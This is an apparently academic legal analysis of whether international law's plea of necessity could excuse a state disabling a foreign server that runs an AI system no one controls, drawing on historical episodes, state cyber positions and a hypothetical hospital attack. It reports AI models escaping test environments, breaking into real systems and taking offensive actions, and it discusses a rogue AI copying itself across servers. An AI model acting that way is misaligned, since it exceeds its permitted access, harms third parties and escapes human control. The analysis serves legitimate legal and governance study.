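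Sloane is probably right that Article 25 went beyond the older cases, and Manton is probably right that most states have since accepted a general defence of necessity. They disagree mainly about when that happened. A state that destroyed or seized foreign property today could therefore expect a court to consider a plea of necessity. But it could not point to an earlier case in which the flag state or host state had agreed that necessity excused such an act.

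## What the episodes imply for an AI system running on foreign servers

No state is known to have disabled a foreign server to stop an AI system running on it. A government that did so would have to rely on the four episodes and on what states have said about striking back at hackers through computers abroad.

Two disclosures in July 2026 made the problem less remote. OpenAI said its models had escaped their closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during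 testing* (2026).

Anthropic judged the misbehaviour to be narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, each incident involved a single copy, and no copy tried to hide what it had done. But in a later experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

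In these incidents, AI systems broke into computers that belonged to someone else, though none came close to the case of a system that keeps running on foreign machines and that nobody in charge can or will switch off. The closest existing law covers hostile cyber operations, and several governments have already said that they might plead necessity in such cases.

### What governments have said

Japan has done the most to turn the plea of necessity into policy. On 1 October 2026 its police and armed forces gained the power to enter a server used for a cyberattack and neutralise it before any damage occurs, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). A senior official compared this power to the ability to strike enemy bases. A separate power to collect and act on communications data will take effect in November 2027, according to the security firm Recorded Future's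 *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

Japan's active cyber defence power covers servers abroad, subject to safeguards that Yamaguchi (山口, 2025) describes in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a commentary for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. The police may act if the need is urgent and leaving the attack alone could seriously harm life, health or property. They can order the server's administrator to remove the malicious code, or remove it themselves. An independent commission must approve the measure beforehand unless there is no time, and officials must first consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. The government told parliament that it does not expect to damage servers physically or stop them from working.

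A panel of experts advised the Japanese government that necessity would be easier to use than countermeasures. A state that takes countermeasures has to prove that the other state broke the law first and that its own response is proportionate to the harm. The panel was right that a state pleading necessity does not need to blame anyone, but the state must show that its act was the only way to protect the interest at stake. Yamaguchi expects this to be hard to prove, so the plea may still fail.

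More than 100 states have now published views on international law in cyberspace, either alone or through a regional body, according to EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Most did so collectively. Shin (신, 2025), in *사이버 공간에서의 국제법 적용에 관한 한국 정부 입장의 현재와 미래*, counted 33 individual states by July 2025, plus the European Union and the African Union. Far fewer have discussed necessity. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page by a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, quotes eight governments, all of them European except Japan's:

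| State | Year | Position on necessity in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 2024 | Available before the full damage is known; damage need not be physical |
| Sweden | 2022 | Applies to cyber operations, but only rarely |
| Germany | 2021 | Available even if the source of the operation is still unclear |
| Japan | 2021 | Available if Article 25 is satisfied |
| Norway | 2021 | Can cover an operation against infrastructure in a third country |
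| Switzerland | 2021 | Narrow exceptions may apply |
| France | 2019 | Not ruled out; measures must remain peaceful |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Can cover offensive cyber operations; inconvenience is not enough |

Norway's position is the most useful to a state that wants to disable a foreign server. Norway thinks that if someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, the injured state may under some conditions disrupt the operation, "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State". But Norway's example assumes an internationally wrongful operation, which normally means that a state is behind it, and that may not be true of an AI system that has escaped from a private company.

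The German and Dutch positions fill part of this gap, because neither government thinks a state must first establish who caused the danger. Germany counts protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. The Dutch government lists the electricity grid, water supply and banks as examples of essential interests, and mentions the loss of almost the entire internet as a danger that might be serious enough. None of the eight passages mentions an AI system acting without human direction.

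### Is unauthorised access always a breach?

Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without permission breaks international law. Germany and Canada think that an operation with negligible effects does not violate sovereignty. Under the African Union's 2024 common position, a state's unauthorised access to infrastructure on another state's territory is a violation even if the effects are slight. China also thinks that unauthorised penetration of networks on a state's territory may be a violation. In July 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* warned that AI was lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and conflicts between countries.

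A later article, Yamaguchi's *越境サイバー行動により生じる主権侵害の評価基準*, traces the same division through espionage, remote police searches and active cyber defence. Yamaguchi suggests that governments should discuss specific kinds of operation instead of choosing between two general theories. That seems sensible for AI systems, because copying a log file, pausing a program and erasing a disk are very different intrusions.

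The disagreement also affects how much we can learn about necessity from future practice. If Germany quietly stopped a program on a foreign server, it could say that the effects were negligible and that it had nothing to excuse. The incident would then be as ambiguous as the bombing of the Torrey Canyon. If the server were in an African country, that country's government could regard the same act as a breach and still accept that necessity excused it.

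German officials could not use this argument for every operation. Shutting down a large system that a company depends on is not negligible, and police work on foreign territory without consent may be unlawful in itself. A government planning to disable an AI system abroad should therefore assume that it needs a legal excuse.

### Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual

The best-known attempt to apply the plea of necessity to computers is Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a set of 154 rules with commentary by international lawyers and practitioners. The manual is not legally binding. In *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*, a presentation to Japan's expert panel, Sakai (酒井, 2024) described it as a private work that broadly matches the views of many states, mainly Western ones.

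Under Rule 26, a state may act in response to a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest if that is the only way to protect the interest. The peril need not come from a computer. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, points out that the drafters turned the negative wording of Article 25 into a permission. They also left out of the rule the conditions about other states' essential interests and the acting state's own contribution to the danger. Both conditions appear in the commentary, so the substance is much the same, but a minister who read only the rule would think it permits more than it does.

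The manual is most permissive about imminence. According to its commentary, a peril is always imminent when the "window of opportunity" to act is about to close. An AI system that can copy itself fits this idea well. A government might find it on one server today and expect it on hundreds tomorrow, so today could be the last chance to stop it, even if the serious harm is months away.

Schaller thought this standard invited abuse and doubted that it reflected customary law. A state could always say that it had to act early because it might not get another chance, and the further off the harm is, the harder it is to show that it will happen. He knew of no case in which a state had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident. He wanted states to agree on procedures for such emergencies, with the 1969 Intervention Convention as a starting point.

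Uncertainty about an AI system is also hard to classify. Schaller discusses a proposal by the lawyer Caroline Foster, who would interpret imminence more generously when the doubt is about a scientific question, such as how a chemical will react, than when it is about what a person will decide. An AI system's next action seems to raise both kinds of doubt, because researchers can study it as they would a chemical, but it may also depend on what the system is asked to do or finds on the network. Schaller would not extend the more generous interpretation to unidentified malicious code, because of the risk of escalation, and the same caution seems right for an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone.

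Japanese officials have offered a more practical test of imminence. The Cabinet Secretariat's *アクセス・無害化*, a draft for the expert panel, notes that hidden attackers can often strike whenever they choose. The government later gave parliament the example of infected devices that regularly contact the attacker's control server although the malware has not been activated. Yamaguchi thinks the peril could be imminent in that case, but not if malware has merely been found and nobody knows what would trigger it or what harm it would do.

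By that standard, a government would need evidence of what a powerful AI system was doing, such as attacks on hospitals or repeated attempts to enter a power company's network. Showing only that the system was running somewhere without permission would not be enough.

### Takedowns of botnets

Police and armed forces already disable programs on other people's machines, most often to break up botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Yamaguchi describes an American operation against the KV Botnet. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, had hijacked old routers in homes and small offices in the United States to make its traffic appear to come from inside the country.

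The FBI sent its commands through the botnet's own communication system. The first command made infected routers reveal technical details such as their internet addresses, while uninfected routers did not respond. The FBI then identified the infected routers in the United States and sent them a command to delete the malware. It had already tested the procedure on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models to make sure it would not damage legitimate files. A further command blocked reinfection, but the owner could undo that by restarting the router.

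The FBI asked an American court for a warrant that gave it 14 days to act and let it keep the operation secret for 60. Internet providers were to notify their customers, and the FBI published an explanation. The operation is a good model for disabling software carefully, but it is not a precedent for doing so abroad. Although the botnet was worldwide, the FBI cleaned only routers in the United States, under American law, so it did not need another state's consent or a plea of necessity.

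Police forces in several countries have also taken down botnets together. In a joint operation, each force can act on its own territory, or the host state can consent to what the others do. Such operations show that cooperation is possible, so when a state pleads necessity, its opponent will ask why that state did not cooperate too.

Military operations come closer to the problem, but governments have said much less about them. US Cyber Command reportedly took the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation, offline around the time of the 2018 midterm elections. In another operation, it hacked accounts used by the Islamic State group to disrupt the group's online propaganda. Some of the group's data was on servers that also held civilian data, and to get approval, the planners had to show that they would hit only the group's data. The public knows of these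 operations partly from officials who spoke to the press, and their unofficial accounts contain no legal claim for other governments to answer.

### How a server compares with the four episodes

| | Torrey Canyon | Fur seals | Estai | Caroline | Server case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Reef on the high seas | High seas near Russian islands | High seas off Newfoundland | Wharf in New York State | Data centre in the host state |
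| Owner | Bermudian company | British subjects, mostly Canadian | Spanish company | American citizen | Often a company from a third state |
| Could the affected state act itself? | Liberia had authority, but probably not the means in time | Yes, Britain could restrain its sealers | Yes, Spain could recall the ship | In law yes, in practice doubtful | Usually yes, if it knows where the server is |
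| Warning | Owners knew that Britain was considering fire | Old notice against poaching; letter announcing the 1893 ban | Radio warnings and warning shots | None about an attack on the steamer | Depends on the acting state |
| Reason given | Danger to the coast | Poaching for the seizures; exceptional circumstances for the ban | Conservation and Canadian law | Self-defence and self-preservation | Probably necessity |
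| Reaction | No protest | Claims over the ships; talks about the ban | Protests from Spain and the European Community | Demand for redress | Unknown |
| Outcome | New treaty | Temporary agreement; claims unresolved in 1895 | Fishing agreement; prosecution dropped | Expression of regret, no payment | No case yet |

The server case most resembles the Caroline, because the machine is on another state's territory. The host state can send police to the data centre or order the operator to disconnect the machine, whereas a flag state may have no officials near its ship. This makes it much harder for a foreign government to show that it had no lawful alternative.

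Destroying a server also differs from destroying a ship because software can be copied. The rebels lost their steamer when the Caroline burned, but erasing an AI system from one server may achieve nothing if it is running on others. An act that does not protect the threatened interest can hardly be the only way to protect it, so the acting state would have to show that this particular copy mattered, perhaps because it was carrying out the attack or controlling the other copies. Britain burned only about a third of the Torrey Canyon's oil, so partial success might be enough. A government might reasonably disable one server to gain a few hours to protect its hospitals.

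If the copies are in several countries, the state needs an excuse for each country in which it acts. Single measures that would reach all the copies do the most harm to everyone else. Vermeer assessed technical options for stopping a rogue AI and found serious limitations and risks in each. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse might damage the electronics, but its effect on the AI is very uncertain, and it could wreck critical infrastructure and lead to nuclear escalation. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt essential services and would probably not work completely. A plea of necessity for either measure would almost certainly fail, because the act would seriously impair other states' essential interests.

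Copying also helps the acting state, because a company with a backup of its software may lose only some working time, whereas a shipowner cannot recover a burned vessel. The acting state can also disable a program reversibly by freezing it, cutting its network connection or revoking its access to the machine, while leaving the data intact for the host state's investigators. This fits the plea of necessity well, because the plea only suspends an obligation while the danger lasts. But someone could restart the program, so the acting state has to weigh reversibility against effectiveness.

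An AI system usually shares its servers with other users. A single server may hold a shop's accounts, a clinic's appointments and the files of customers in a dozen countries. These users may notice nothing if the acting state can isolate the AI system, but if it has to shut down the whole building, it may interrupt services that the host state's own population depends on. An attack on equipment that handles communications for a whole region, an example Schaller gives, could also infringe the rights of states that had nothing to do with the danger.

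### Twelve hours without an answer

Suppose an AI system is running without authorisation in a data centre in state B. A company from state C owns the building and the servers. The system has broken into hospital networks in state A, where it is disrupting intensive care. State A has traced the attack, sent B the evidence and the server's location, and asked B to disconnect it. Twelve hours later, B has not replied. State A's engineers can enter the server remotely and suspend the system without touching the other customers' files.

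A could easily show an essential interest and a grave peril that has already begun. Its interest in keeping patients alive also outweighs B's interest in preventing a small intrusion on one server. But B's silence is not consent, because consent must actually be given, and it does not prove that B has broken the law. Many states think a government must take reasonable steps when it knows that someone is using its territory to attack another state, and A might take countermeasures if B failed to do so. After twelve hours, though, B may still be checking whether the evidence is genuine.

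Whether twelve hours is long enough depends on how quickly patients are being harmed and on whom A contacted. If A reached B's cybersecurity agency and explained that patients could die that night, B's silence is strong evidence that it will not act in time. Silence after a note to B's embassy on a Saturday evening is very little evidence of that.

A should also have contacted the company, because the owner of a server can switch it off without breaching anyone's sovereignty. A phone call to the data centre might have ended the danger, and a tribunal would certainly ask whether A had made one. If the company did not answer, C's government might have been able to reach its managers. A could also have disconnected the hospitals from the internet, blocked traffic from the server or repaired the flaw that let the system in. Disconnecting the hospitals would not be a real alternative if doctors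 could not treat patients without the network. Yamaguchi lists blocking communications, software patches and legal proceedings as possible alternatives to hacking a foreign server, and would judge the choice on what the government knew at the time.

A's own role could also defeat the plea. If a company in A had built the system and let it escape, B could argue that A had contributed to the danger. The contribution has to be substantial, and a private company's mistake is not automatically attributable to the state. But A would have difficulty pleading necessity if its own agency had run the failed test, or if A had known of the escape for weeks and done nothing. Poor security at the hospitals could also count against A. Yamaguchi notes that a state invites criticism if the attacker used a well-known flaw that a patch would probably have fixed.

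#### If A suspends the system remotely

A can cite the Torrey Canyon, where Britain destroyed foreign property to stop a spreading danger and met no protest. The episode also shows the danger of waiting, since much of the oil escaped while Britain gave the salvors time. B can answer that the ship was a wreck outside any state's territory, that Britain never pleaded necessity, and that the 1969 treaty normally requires consultation, for which A allowed only half a day.

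Russia's 1893 letter is useful to A mainly as a model for its own letter to B. A could explain why it acted immediately, describe the measure as provisional and propose a permanent arrangement. B's best reply is that Britain proposed an agreement three weeks later and Russia accepted most of it, so negotiation was possible. B can also cite the arbitrator Asser, who held in 1902 that Russian cruisers could not enforce Russian law beyond the territorial sea without a treaty. A's police have an even weaker claim to enforce A's law inside B than Russia had to pursue a schooner on the high seas.

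Canada's seizure of the Estai gives A an example of restraint. Canada warned the Spanish fleet before it acted, used limited force and released the trawler within a week. A could likewise suspend the system briefly and then return control of the server. But A should not copy Canada's reliance on its own statute. A cyber defence law can set rules for when A's officials may act and who must approve it, but it cannot give them rights over a server in B.

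The Caroline is A's strongest precedent on territory, because the United States and Britain agreed that an overpowering necessity could briefly suspend respect for another state's territory. A could also use Webster's test as a checklist. To meet the modern equivalents of its conditions, A would warn the data centre, wait for B's officials if patients could safely wait, leave other customers alone, and suspend the system instead of erasing it.

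B would reply that the United States never accepted that Britain had met this test, that the two governments were discussing an armed attack, and that Britain eventually expressed regret. The last point does not weaken A's case much, because A could defend its operation and still apologise for the intrusion, as Lord Ashburton did. A should preferably apologise by the next morning, since Ashburton's apology came four years after the attack.

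C has a weaker complaint than a flag state would. The servers are under B's authority, not C's, so A has not intruded on C's territory. But C could take up the company's claim for any damage. The owner of the data centre may be innocent, and Ashburton's deleted paragraph suggests that even he might have paid an innocent owner. A would strengthen its case by offering compensation without waiting for a tribunal to decide whether it owed any.

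A has a good chance of succeeding with a plea of necessity if it called the company, could not protect the patients any other way and suspended only the one system. It would probably fail if it sent B a single message and then erased the server.

#### If A destroys the server physically

If A instead fired a missile at the data centre or sent soldiers to blow up the server room, necessity would not excuse the use of force. Without B's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, A would have to claim self-defence. If the AI system's operation against hospitals killed patients, it might be serious enough to count as an armed attack, but A would also have to persuade others that an AI system with no state behind it can commit one. Governments already disagree about attacks by armed groups, which, unlike an AI system, have human members.

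None of the four episodes fills this gap. Only the raid on the Caroline was a physical attack on foreign soil, and it took place more than a century before the UN Charter. B could even cite the raid against A, since the United States protested at the time.

A cannot avoid the problem by destroying the servers over a network. Several governments treat a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Yamaguchi gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. If A sent commands that made the servers overheat and burn, the damage would also be physical. Hacking B's power grid to cut off the data centre might be worse, because some governments think a long power cut could amount to force even without physical damage.

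A might also send unarmed technicians to enter the building and unplug the machine. This would breach B's sovereignty more visibly than a remote command, but A could at least argue necessity if nobody used or threatened violence. The Caroline would support A's case for the same reason as it does with remote disabling, and B could give the same answers. B could also arrest the technicians and might refuse to release them, as New York refused to release Alexander McLeod.
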